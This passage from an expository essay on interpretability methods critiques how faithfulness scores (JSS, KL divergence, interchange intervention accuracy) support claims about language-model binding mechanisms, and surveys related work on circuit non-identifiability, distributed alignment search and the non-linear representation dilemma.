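Gur-Arieh and colleagues contrast their full model's 0.95 with the 0.44 of the "prevailing view", the average for the one-hot prediction at the positional index. If the network gave the answer at that index the same probability in every combination, a JSS of 0.44 would mean a probability of about 0.24. The contrast is somewhat unfair to the older hypothesis, because the one-hot prediction has no fitted numbers and must put all its probability on one group, while the full model can spread its predictions. The Gaussian alone, which is still purely positional, averages 0.76. About three fifths of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 therefore comes from allowing the positional signal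 to be vague, and the rest comes from adding the other two mechanisms.

Some of the ablated models appear not to have been refit. When the question asks for the person, the lexical term alone scores 0.12, while the uniform guess scores 0.44. A model with only that term could match the uniform guess by setting its weights to zero, so 0.12 can't be the result of a successful refit. It looks more like the score of a fixed one-hot prediction, as does the score of the reflexive term alone in two of the three columns. If the other reduced models were not refit either, the table overstates how much each removed term contributes.

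### Rankings that change with the measure

The study also reports KL divergences in both directions. These are the results for questions about the person, again for Gemma-2-2B on the music task:

| Causal model | JSS | KL, network to causal model | KL, causal model to network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 2.14 | 2.10 |
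| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 1.75 | 4.51 |
| One-hot prediction at the positional index | 0.42 | 6.41 | 3.41 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 2.71 | 7.57 |

The one-hot prediction scores worse than the uniform guess on JSS and on KL from the network to the causal model, because it gives zero probability to answers that the network often gives. It scores clearly better on KL in the other direction, which penalises the uniform guess for spreading probability over answers that the network almost never gives. Whether the old positional account is better than a uniform guess therefore depends on which error matters more. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two are nearly tied on JSS, and the one-hot prediction scores slightly better for questions about the person.

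Removing the lexical term slightly lowers the KL from the causal model to the network, from 0.31 to 0.30. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same small improvement on both fitted tasks. The full model is identical to the reduced one when every lexical weight is zero, so it can do worse only because the fitting minimised a different quantity. The 0.01 difference is trivial, but it confirms that the data contain very little evidence for a lexical mechanism when the answer comes first in its group.

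Which term matters most for these questions also depends on the measure. Removing the reflexive term does more damage than removing the positional term when measured by KL from the network to the causal model, but removing the positional term does more than twice as much damage when KL is measured in the other direction. The full model is far better than the one-hot prediction or the uniform guess on every measure, which is enough to support the study's main conclusion.

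### What the 0.95 covers

The researchers averaged over 150 runs before comparing the network with the causal model, so the run-by-run JSS can't be higher than the reported one and may be much lower. Averaging cancels out the network's biases toward particular words, but it also hides whether the network mixes signals within each run or only across runs. Suppose that, for some combination of indices, the network's average distribution gives "jam" and "ale" 0.5 each. The network may combine the positional and lexical signals on every run, splitting the probability between the two words. Or it may follow the positional signal on half the runs and the lexical signal on the other half, giving all the probability to one word each time. The equation describes the first kind of network, but the averaged data would look the same for both. Scoring the causal model on the 1.2 million individual distributions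 could settle the question.

The test set contains new combinations of indices but no new positions. Each lexical weight appears in about 280 of the fitted distributions, so a typical test measures whether a weight, such as the one for group 8, still works with combinations of the other two indices that it wasn't fitted with. This tests whether the contributions add up, but not whether the equation works for a list of 25 groups, which would need lexical and reflexive weights that nobody has fitted. The names, genres and sentence template are also the same in all three parts of the data.

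Another limit is that the swap replaces the whole vector at the last token, so all three indices change at once. The researchers calculate these indices from the texts instead of reading them from the network's activations, which makes the causal model close to a regression that predicts the network's answer from three facts about a pair of texts. Its success shows that the saved vector carries information about all three indices, since their effects on the output can be distinguished across combinations, but not that the network stores them as separate variables. To show that, a researcher would have to change one part of the vector and find that the answer changed as if only $i_P$ had changed. However, because swapping the whole vector requires no trained alignment, the result can't be an artifact of one.

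The score also covers fewer networks and tasks than the study as a whole. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the equation to two networks, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the music and sports tasks. They observed the qualitative pattern, with strong positional control at the ends of the list and a mixture in the middle, in nine networks with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on the boxes and music tasks, but only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten tasks. The pattern also held when they randomly chose the wording of each group from 12 phrasings, such as "is stored in" and "ended up in".

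They also write in the abstract that the model generalises to much longer, open-ended text. To test this, they put filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups of the boxes task, up to 500 tokens at a time, and counted how often the answer after a swap matched each mechanism. The results stayed similar until the text was about ten times longer. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional and unexplained answers became somewhat more common. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They did not report a JSS for any of these texts. The language model may still use the same three mechanisms, but their balance shifts, so the 44 numbers fitted on short texts would probably be wrong for the longest ones.

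### Evidence beyond the score

A score for the equation can't settle whether the reflexive mechanism exists, because a finished answer in the saved vector would produce the same output. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual input so that its answer was a food missing from the original input. In the example, Ann would love cod instead of pie. A vector containing the finished answer should make the network output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. The network didn't output "cod" but fell back on the positional mechanism, with the usual scatter around the predicted group. The same happened when they replaced "Ann" in the counterfactual input with a name missing from the original, which left the lexical mechanism with nothing to look up.

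Perhaps the network did have the finished answer but suppressed it because the word wasn't in the text. Repeating the swap one layer later tested this. This time the network did output the missing answer, so it doesn't generally suppress words that are absent from the text. Together, the two results are convincing evidence that the vector at the chosen layer holds something that needs the original text to become an answer, and that one layer later it holds the answer.

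A related experiment used attention knockout, which stops one position in the text from attending to another in selected layers. The researchers made the usual swap and blocked the last token from attending to the word that the reflexive pointer should lead to. The network no longer gave that word as its answer. When they made the swap one layer later, the block had no effect, as expected if the last token already holds the answer.

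Swaps at other positions address the worry about separate variables, at least in part. Take "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q. Which box is the ball in?", and suppose we replace the vectors at "A" and "Q" with those from a second text:

- If the second text has the same two clauses in reverse order, each box still goes with the same object, but the vector at "A" now comes from the second clause. A network that uses the positions stored there will answer "A".
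- If the second text instead exchanges the objects, the boxes keep their positions, but the vector at "A" comes from a text in which box A holds the ball. A network that uses the object stored there will also answer "A".

A similar pair, with the question "What is in box Q?", tests the reflexive pointer. In each case only one kind of information changes, which the swaps at the last token can't do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these swaps redirected the answer about as reliably as those at the last token. In Gemma-2-2B, the positional and lexical information took effect in layers 12 to 19, and the reflexive information in layers 6 to 12. This difference is good evidence that the reflexive signal is distinct from the other two. The positional and lexical signals share layers, and the experiment doesn't show whether they occupy different parts of the vector.

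Further knockouts traced the route the information takes. Preventing the last token from reading the queried item in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also preventing it from reading the token after that item, which apparently holds a copy, reduced accuracy to 8%. Another knockout tested the claim that the reflexive signal needs an extra step, in which the queried item in the question picks up a pointer from its earlier appearance in the list. Blocking that step in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6% when the answer came first in its group. When the answer came last, the lexical mechanism could work without this step, and accuracy was still 90% even when the queried item could not read any item in the list.

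These knockouts measure whether the network still answers correctly on ordinary texts. They support the proposed route for the information but don't test the Gaussian or the weights. A knockout can also push the network into states it never normally enters, but general disruption would not explain why one block greatly reduces accuracy while a broader one barely affects it.

### Replications and rival accounts

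In the most extensive follow-up, *Shifting Mechanisms*, a separate team (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) ran the swaps on 22 networks, including all nine from the original study. They used the original study's datasets, with 1,000 swaps for each of 29 combinations of task and question type. They asked whether the balance between mechanisms depends on how a network encodes the order of its tokens. Thirteen of the networks, including the original nine, use rotary position embedding (RoPE) in the same way in every attention layer. The other nine vary how they apply RoPE between layers, and some omit it from certain layers.

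In all 13 uniform networks, more swaps matched the positional mechanism than either of the other two. In all nine mixed networks, the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the most matches. The table gives the percentage of swaps that matched each mechanism in four of the networks.

| Network | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | None of the three | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (uniform) | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
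| Gemma-2-2B (uniform) | 26.2 | 16.9 | 23.6 | 31.1 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-4-2B (mixed) | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B (mixed) | 12.7 | 15.1 | 25.4 | 6.5 | 40.3 |

This confirms that all three kinds of answer occur well beyond the original networks, that no single mechanism accounts for them, and that the balance between them depends on the network's design. The "largest share" is also often modest, since only four of the 13 uniform networks followed the positional mechanism more often than the other two combined. In Gemma-2-2B, the network behind the 0.95, nearly a third of the answers matched none of the three. The equation can account for many of these answers through the width of its Gaussian, but a simple count can't.

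The study isn't a replication of the 0.95, because Enouen and Galhotra counted answers and did not fit the equation. They also swapped the vectors at four token positions in these networks, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe swapping only the vector at the last token. Even so, 40% of the swaps in Gemma-4-12B had no effect, and an equation without a term for the original answer would predict those cases badly.

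To find the cause of the difference, Enouen and Galhotra compared networks of 665 million parameters that another group had trained identically except for their attention design. On the boxes task, the version with RoPE throughout followed the positional mechanism in 17.6% of swaps and the lexical one in 56.6%. Limiting half the layers to nearby tokens did not reduce the positional share. Removing RoPE from the other layers as well cut the positional share to 10.0% and raised the lexical share to 68.6%. A classifier could still identify an item's place in the list from this network's activations, but its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 82.7%.

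They then used the mechanisms to predict behaviour on ordinary long-text tasks. A more lexical network, which relies more on content, should be good at finding everything relevant but worse at telling similar labels apart. In texts with four labelled numbers, whose labels shared two of their four words, the network with RoPE throughout found the right number 84.6% of the time and the more lexical network 57.4%. When the task was to return several numbers stored under one label, the more lexical network scored 80.8 and the RoPE network 35.0. Predicting behaviour without intervening on the network is a valuable check on a causal explanation. The link between mechanism and behaviour is loose, though, because the intermediate design also did worse on similar labels without becoming more lexical, and at longer lengths about half its errors were of a different kind.

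Enouen and Galhotra also looked briefly at three networks that replace most attention layers with other components. In two of them, RecurrentGemma-2B and Granite-4.0-H-1B, nearly half the answers matched none of the three mechanisms. These networks may use another mechanism, or they may be too small to do the task reliably.

Li and colleagues reproduced this pattern in Gemma-2-2B with ten groups, where the positional mechanism was strong at the ends of the list and weak in the middle. Their evidence is less independent because Geiger worked on both studies, and they tested only the positional mechanism. But they judged individual swaps instead of averages, and most swaps between queries about the first three groups and the last one worked. This shows that positional control at the ends is not just a product of averaging. It does not show how the mechanisms combine on single runs in the middle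 of the list, where the equation is needed most.

Some later research treats the three mechanisms as established. For example, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses them to summarize how binding works. The most direct criticism comes from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, who argue in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) that research on binding has concentrated on very short texts with few entities and has treated binding as one-dimensional. The criticism about length hardly applies to Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study, which used 20 groups and up to 10,000 tokens of filler, but the one about dimensions does. In their tasks, every group in a text expresses the same relation, so the group's number is enough to find the answer. In ordinary prose, one sentence may say both where Sean was born and where he lives now,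 and a clause number can't distinguish the two cities.

Dai and colleagues propose that the network stores two numbers for each such fact, one for the entity and one for the relation, assigned in order of appearance. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they found a few directions in the activations of a middle layer from which they could read both numbers. The activations form a grid when plotted along two of these directions, with one cell for each pair of numbers. Shifting an activation along the grid by one entity or one relation lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the neighbouring cell, while disturbances in random directions had little effect. Each shift along the grid changes one proposed variable and leaves the other alone, unlike the swaps that produced the 0.95.

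The grid extends the positional mechanism more than it refutes the other two. Dai and colleagues phrased their questions by analogy, as in "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so that the network couldn't answer by matching words in the question to words in the text. The lexical mechanism could therefore contribute little. Nobody has yet scored the grid and the three-part equation on the same interventions.

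All these results come from models with public weights, and they may not hold for the most capable models. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that the non-frontier models it examined struggled with a task that probably requires storing several bindings on a single token, but newer frontier models could do it. The frontier models may have developed more sophisticated ways to bind entities, in which case an equation fitted to Gemma-2-2B could be missing a mechanism that matters in them.

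## From a high score to a claim about mechanism

The 0.95 in the worked case is a fact about predictions. The claim that a language model looks up entities with three particular mechanisms goes further, and it takes four premises to get there:

1. The causal model predicts the network's outputs under the tested interventions.
2. Plausible rival models would have predicted those outputs less well.
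3. The tests reach the situations that the claim covers.
4. The alignment did not create the match.

If all four hold, a researcher can reasonably conclude that the network uses the mechanism the causal model describes. A faithfulness score directly supports only the first. The second is easy to neglect because a researcher can report a high score without writing down a rival causal model. The third depends on the choice of inputs and interventions, and the fourth depends on how freely the researcher could fit the alignment.

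### Why correct predictions are not enough

The position model can predict the network's outputs even if the network doesn't use the position model's mechanism. On ordinary questions about who loves what, for example, the word model predicts the same answers. Someone who relies on the first premise alone reasons that if the network uses the position model's mechanism, the position model will predict its outputs, and then concludes from successful predictions that the network uses that mechanism. This mistake is called affirming the consequent.

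A failed prediction is more conclusive than a successful one. If the position model predicts "Pete" after a swap and the network outputs "Ann", then either the position model or its alignment with the network is wrong.

Correct predictions can still be evidence, but their strength depends on what the rivals predicted. Bayes' rule expresses this for two causal models, A and B:

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{data})}{P(B\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid A)}{P(\text{data}\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

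Suppose the position model and the word model each give their predicted name a probability of 0.9 and the other name 0.1. If both predict "Ann" after a swap, the first ratio on the right is 1 whatever the network outputs. Any number of such swaps would leave the odds unchanged. If the position model predicts "Pete" and the word model predicts "Ann", an output of "Pete" multiplies the odds in favour of the position model by 9. Three such outputs multiply the odds by 729, provided the swaps are independent.

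A pooled score hides this difference. Suppose the two models make the same prediction on 950 of 1,000 swaps, and the network's output always matches the position model's prediction. The word model then has an IIA of 95%, although it is wrong on all 50 swaps where the two predictions differ.

For full next-token distributions, the KL divergence gives the same comparison. If tokens follow the network's distribution $p$, the average evidence per token for A over B, in bits, is

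$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log_2\frac{q_A}{q_B}\Big]=D(p\,\|\,q_B)-D(p\,\|\,q_A).$$

Overwhelming evidence for a causal model over a rival doesn't rule out a large error in the causal model. In the earlier example, the network gave "Ann" 0.9 and "Pete" 0.1, and the causal model gave them 0.6 and 0.4. The causal model's KL divergence was 0.33 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for a uniform guess. Each token therefore favours the causal model by 0.20 bits on average, and fifty tokens would typically multiply the odds in its favour by more than a thousand, even though 0.6 is a poor estimate of 0.9.

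The last ratio in Bayes' rule is the prior odds, which reflect what the researcher knew before the test. For "Who loves pie?", the word model is less probable before the test because attention can't carry information about the food back to the name, which comes earlier in the text.

This comparison can rank only the models that someone has written down. In the worked case, the full equation clearly beat a uniform guess and the older positional account, but nobody has scored it against Dai and colleagues' grid on the same interventions. A fair comparison also requires a rival model with similar flexibility to fit the data, which the older positional account lacked.

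### How many explanations fit a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, so that they could count how many rivals pass the usual tests. Their main example has two inputs (A and B), two hidden layers of three units and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks separately for "A without B" and "B without A", and accepts either.

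The researchers searched in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They tried every subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then labelled the units in each subnetwork as logic gates, in every way consistent with the activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for units that could be aligned with the intermediate variables. They found 159 alignments with a perfect IIA, and both algorithms had some.

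Some of the 45,543 interpretations may be more similar than they sound. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 if neither of its inputs is true, 0.5 if one is, and 1 if both are. We would label the same unit OR if we counted activations above 0.25 as true, but AND if we set the threshold at 0.75.

The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss because each passes the standard test for a causal model. But that test is weak here because, apart from added noise, XOR has only four inputs, and so only 16 pairs of original and counterfactual inputs. IIA as the paper defines it also tests each variable separately, and swapping several at once might have eliminated some of the 159.

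The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks, but they also have far more components that could yield alternative explanations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

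Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it involves one more unit.

More data wouldn't necessarily help, because incompatible explanations can fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability and distinguishes it from estimation error, such as variation between datasets. It traces non-identifiability to two sources. The questions asked of the network may be too weak to separate the explanations, in which case the paper recommends restricting which explanations are permitted. Or the network may contain several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, in which case the paper recommends more targeted interventions. If there are several mechanisms, "the network uses A" and "the network uses B" can both be true, while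 "the network uses A rather than B" is false.

### Different circuits in a language model

The same kind of ambiguity appears in GPT-2. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. They set every connection outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

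Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. In 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

The results don't fully support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the network performs the task through many different mechanisms, all active in normal use. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. The second circuit must either need some of the 96 connections it shares with the first or work only when the rest of the network is inactive.

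Another result suggests a common core. A circuit of only three connections in a chain gave the right name 86.7% of the time. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, it no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, though it still found good circuits when they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. Two circuits that share few connections may therefore still share the most important ones. Two different circuits might also implement the same causal model, since a circuit doesn't specify what its components compute.

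One comparison favours using the full next-token distribution, because doing so produced more consistent circuits. Chen and colleagues ran another search method with one of two goals, getting the task right or matching the network's distribution over the whole vocabulary. For the names task, the smallest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when the goal was getting the task right and 34% when it was matching the distribution. For predicting parameter names in Python documentation, the figures were 11% and 34%. The circuits that matched the distribution were also larger, but random circuits of their size would overlap by only about 1% and 5% on the two tasks. Matching the whole distribution is more demanding, so fewer circuits can do it. However, Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the added consistency comes from connections that preserve general features of the output and matter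 little for the task.

### What counts as the same mechanism

Even the claim that two networks share a circuit depends on how the researcher compares them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. For example, given proofs of $p$ and $q$ and the goal "$p$ and $q$", the network should output the command that combines the two proofs. They generated the problems from fixed rules, so every network had the same task.

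Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, and listed the ten most heavily used attention heads in each circuit. On problems that both networks solved, the lists had an average overlap of 0.67, on a scale from 0 (no heads in common) to 1 (identical lists). But many heads had tied scores, and the procedure broke ties by head number, which favoured the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. The abstract posted in July 2026 had listed the set of attention heads among the stable results, so the apparent agreement had misled them too.

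Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.16, almost the same as the 0.155 of a random baseline. However, Sheng and Fu also removed components that belonged to the circuits for proofs with several rules but not to the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse network, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed above 99%. This is good evidence that the removed components matter for combining rules, but it doesn't show that they are the only ones that could do it. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties, the score of a random baseline and the level at which they compared circuits.

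Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, explain why a network should not be expected to have only one interpretation. An interpretation depends on which variables the researcher chooses and how they map onto the network. At one extreme, the network's own circuit counts as an interpretation, though a useless one. At the other, a causal model whose only variable is the output fits every network with the same behaviour. A more abstract interpretation is simpler but fits more networks, so it reveals less about any particular one.

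Their solution is to treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, renaming the variables or changing their units doesn't create a new mechanism.

Sun and Toneva also devised a test of whether two networks share an interpretation that doesn't require knowing the interpretation. They create variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and check whether the network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, as expected by chance.

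The validation used six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two count its elements. Each algorithm was implemented in 100 transformers, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms and 0.43 within the sorting group. The internal activations therefore contained evidence for distinguishing algorithms that accuracy could barely tell apart. However, the transformers were built to use known algorithms, and a high score between two networks doesn't identify the mechanism they share.

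### Intervening until the candidates agree

A researcher who can list the rival causal models can test them efficiently by running the interventions on which they disagree. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) turn this strategy into a procedure with a guarantee. They tested it on image classifiers, where they could check every result.

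In the simpler of their two studies, each image shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink. The first digit is a pointer. If it is below 5, it selects the second digit, and otherwise it selects the third. The network must report whether the selected digit is 5 or more. A separate part of the network reads each digit and reduces it to one bit, which should indicate whether the digit is 5 or more.

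The auditor sees only images in which large digits are red and small ones green. Each bit might therefore depend on the digit's shape, on its colour, on whether both indicate "large", or on whether at least one does. Four possibilities for each of three digits give 4³ = 64 candidate causal models, and all of them fit every image the auditor sees.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a limit on what any auditor can learn from observation alone. Suppose two candidates fit all the observations but disagree on a share $\delta$ of the possible interventions. The auditor has the same data whichever candidate is true, so it must give the same report either way. Wherever the candidates disagree, that report is wrong about at least one of them. The report's error rates for the two candidates therefore add up to at least $\delta$, so at least one is $\delta/2$ or more.

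In this task, for any causal model an auditor reports from observation alone, there is a network consistent with the data for which the model mispredicts at least 36% of interventions, averaged over the observed images. The interventions change up to two variables, for example by recolouring one digit and replacing another. Collecting more images of the same kind can't lower this 36% minimum.

The procedure escapes the limit by intervening:

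1. List all the candidates that fit the observations.
2. Find the cheapest permitted intervention on which at least two of them disagree.
3. Run it on the network and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong answer.
4. Repeat until no permitted intervention separates the remaining candidates.

At that point, all the remaining models make the same predictions about every permitted intervention. If the true model was on the original list, it remains, because it never made a wrong prediction. All the remaining models are then right about every permitted intervention, including those nobody ran. Their predictions may still differ for larger interventions, so the guarantee doesn't require a unique explanation.

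When the only interventions allowed were image edits that each changed at most two variables, the procedure never needed more than six edits. No method can guarantee fewer, because each answer is one of two values and so can at best halve the list of 64 candidates. The edits changed 8.6 variables in total on average, compared with 25.9 when Khanzadeh and colleagues chose interventions at random. Across several ways of choosing interventions, every guarantee held in 53,496 runs where the true model was among the candidates.

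The guarantee depends on the true model being on the list. Khanzadeh and colleagues also built networks in which the pointer's bit encodes the digit's size but has no effect on the output, which depends on a second, hidden reading of the pointer. None of the 64 candidates describes such a network. Even when they allowed interventions on the bits as well as the image, and up to two changes at a time, the procedure always stopped with its candidates in agreement, and its guarantee was always false. All 64 candidates predict that flipping the pointer's bit would select the other digit, so the procedure never tested that assumption.

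The remedy is to run some interventions on which the candidates agree. Twenty random interventions exposed 93% of the false guarantees. A study comparing candidates therefore needs two sets of tests, one chosen to separate them and one chosen at random to check whether they are all wrong.

Khanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their networks expose each variable in a single unit, and that a network with distributed representations would first need a learned alignment. Language models also have no complete list of candidate mechanisms, and one wrong prediction shouldn't eliminate a causal model that is only approximately right. Likelihood ratios suit language models better because they lower a candidate's odds without excluding it.

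The design of the tests does carry over. The swaps between four-clause texts in the worked case are separating interventions because each mechanism predicts a different answer. Looking for answers that match no mechanism is a way to check whether the list of mechanisms is complete. Enouen and Galhotra found many such answers in Gemma-2-2B, so the three mechanisms, at least in their exact form, were not a complete list.

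### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Several explanations can be correct at once if they describe the network at different levels of detail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a program that implements gradient descent, the standard training procedure. The same program may also implement Adam, a more specific version of gradient descent, with a particular step size. Similarly, "the network stores the clause number" can be true alongside a more detailed account of how it computes that number.

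This reply doesn't apply to the XOR results. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and use the same kind of simplification, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Their 159 alignments differ in this way.

A stronger reply is that "uses a mechanism" means only that the mechanism predicts what the network does under intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard come close to this view. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, once the network's activations are translated into suitable variables. If two algorithms meet this condition, the network implements both.

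How permissive this is depends on which translations and interventions we allow. Consider two systems that decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike:

- System 1 stores whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, then compares the two values.
- System 2 also stores whether the first pair matches, but never uses that value. It computes the final answer directly from all four shapes.

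Overwriting the value for the first pair changes the output of System 1 but not that of System 2, so we would conclude from an interchange test that swaps only this value that System 2 doesn't use System 1's algorithm. But we can work out whether the second pair matches from the two values in System 2, the match for the first pair and the final answer. If we accept this translation and also allow interventions that rewrite a rule instead of just overwriting a value, System 1's algorithm is a causal abstraction of System 2. To simulate "the first pair matches", for example, we would fix the stored value at "true" and make System 2 compute its answer from the second pair alone.

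Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that System 2 implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. They suggest that people who object are reacting to a bad explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in cases we haven't examined. Suppose a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces. If the child judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell "up" from "down". A contrived translation that fits only the shapes and faces would give us no reason to expect this.

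They apply the same standard to language models, and cite work in which locating a causal variable helped predict performance on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira. On this view, success on new inputs is evidence that the explanation uses variables natural to the network, and is a better reason to prefer one explanation over another than a small advantage on the original interventions.

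### What each side must concede

Even a perfect score can't establish that a causal model is the single true mechanism. Some differences between explanations are matters of description, such as the level of detail or the units of a variable. No experiment can decide between two causal models that make the same predictions under every intervention anyone could run. Where a network has several sufficient mechanisms, the correct explanation has to include more than one.

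Someone who holds that prediction under intervention is enough has to give up some claims too. They can't say that a network uses the clause number instead of the queried food unless some permitted intervention separates the two. They also have to include interventions that haven't been run, or any account that fits past results would qualify. And if every translation is allowed, almost any network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it, so useful claims need limits on the translation. Geiger and colleagues, who acknowledge this problem, argue that the right limits depend on what we want to predict and how the network learns, but they don't specify them.

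The networks with the unused pointer bit show why the choice of interventions matters in practice. When Khanzadeh and colleagues edited only the images, their procedure produced the explanation that these networks read the pointer by its colour, which correctly predicted the effect of every permitted edit. Yet the bit that was supposed to represent the pointer tracked its shape and had no effect on the output. The explanation would therefore help someone predict how the networks respond to recoloured digits, but not control them by changing that bit.

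## When a flexible mapping produces the match

A high faithfulness score is weak evidence about a network if the alignment created the agreement. In the worked case, Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping the whole vector at the last token, which left them no alignment to train. Many other tests swap only part of a vector, chosen by a training procedure. A high score is weaker evidence about the network when that procedure has more freedom.

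### How distributed alignment search works

In distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, the researcher looks for a few directions in a layer's activations that carry one variable of the causal model. The directions need not line up with individual neurons. A swap has three steps:

1. Multiply the vectors from the original and counterfactual runs by the same rotation matrix, which expresses both in new coordinates.
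2. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the original run's vector with those of the counterfactual run.
3. Rotate the result back and let the remaining layers run.

If the two vectors are $h_b$ and $h_s$, and the columns of $P$ are the $k$ chosen directions, the network continues from

$$h_b+PP^\top(h_s-h_b).$$

Gradient descent finds the rotation. For each pair of inputs, the causal model predicts the answer after the swap, and training adjusts the rotation to raise the probability the network gives that answer. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and $k$ in advance.

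DAS can find structure that a search over neurons misses. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on the earlier task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike, and tested the causal model that stores whether each pair matches. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons and 0.73 for the alignment with individual neurons that was closest to the one DAS learned.

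However, training optimises almost the same quantity that the researcher later reports as faithfulness. In these experiments, the reported IIAs were measured on the training pairs, and each was the best of three runs. The procedure also has a lot of freedom. Choosing 256 directions in a vector of 768 numbers, as in one of the BERT experiments, leaves 256 × 512 = 131,072 numbers free to vary, compared with 44 for the equation in the worked case.

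The BERT experiment also shows how a perfect score can mislead. On the task from the 2020 study of "dance" and "move", DAS found directions with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside those directions, which split them into parts that stored the two words separately, with an IIA of up to 0.98. They concluded that the network had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. In the network that compares pairs of objects, a second rotation failed to separate the two objects, with an IIA of about 0.5, so that network did seem to have computed whether they matched.

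### The theorem

A rotation is only one kind of invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow any invertible map, however convoluted. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task, with perfect agreement on all interchange interventions. The proof rests on five assumptions:

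- We could number all the possible inputs, as we can with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every ordinary input.

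Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. They prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding.

The proof builds a lookup table into the map. Suppose the original input is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" and the counterfactual input is "Tom loves pie, Sue loves jam. Who loves pie?" The map assigns each text its own code and writes that code into every coordinate, so these texts might become (0.31, 0.31) and (0.72, 0.72). We align the first coordinate with the causal model's variable. Since 0.72 identifies the whole counterfactual text, a table can translate it into "clause 1" for the position model or "pie" for the word model.

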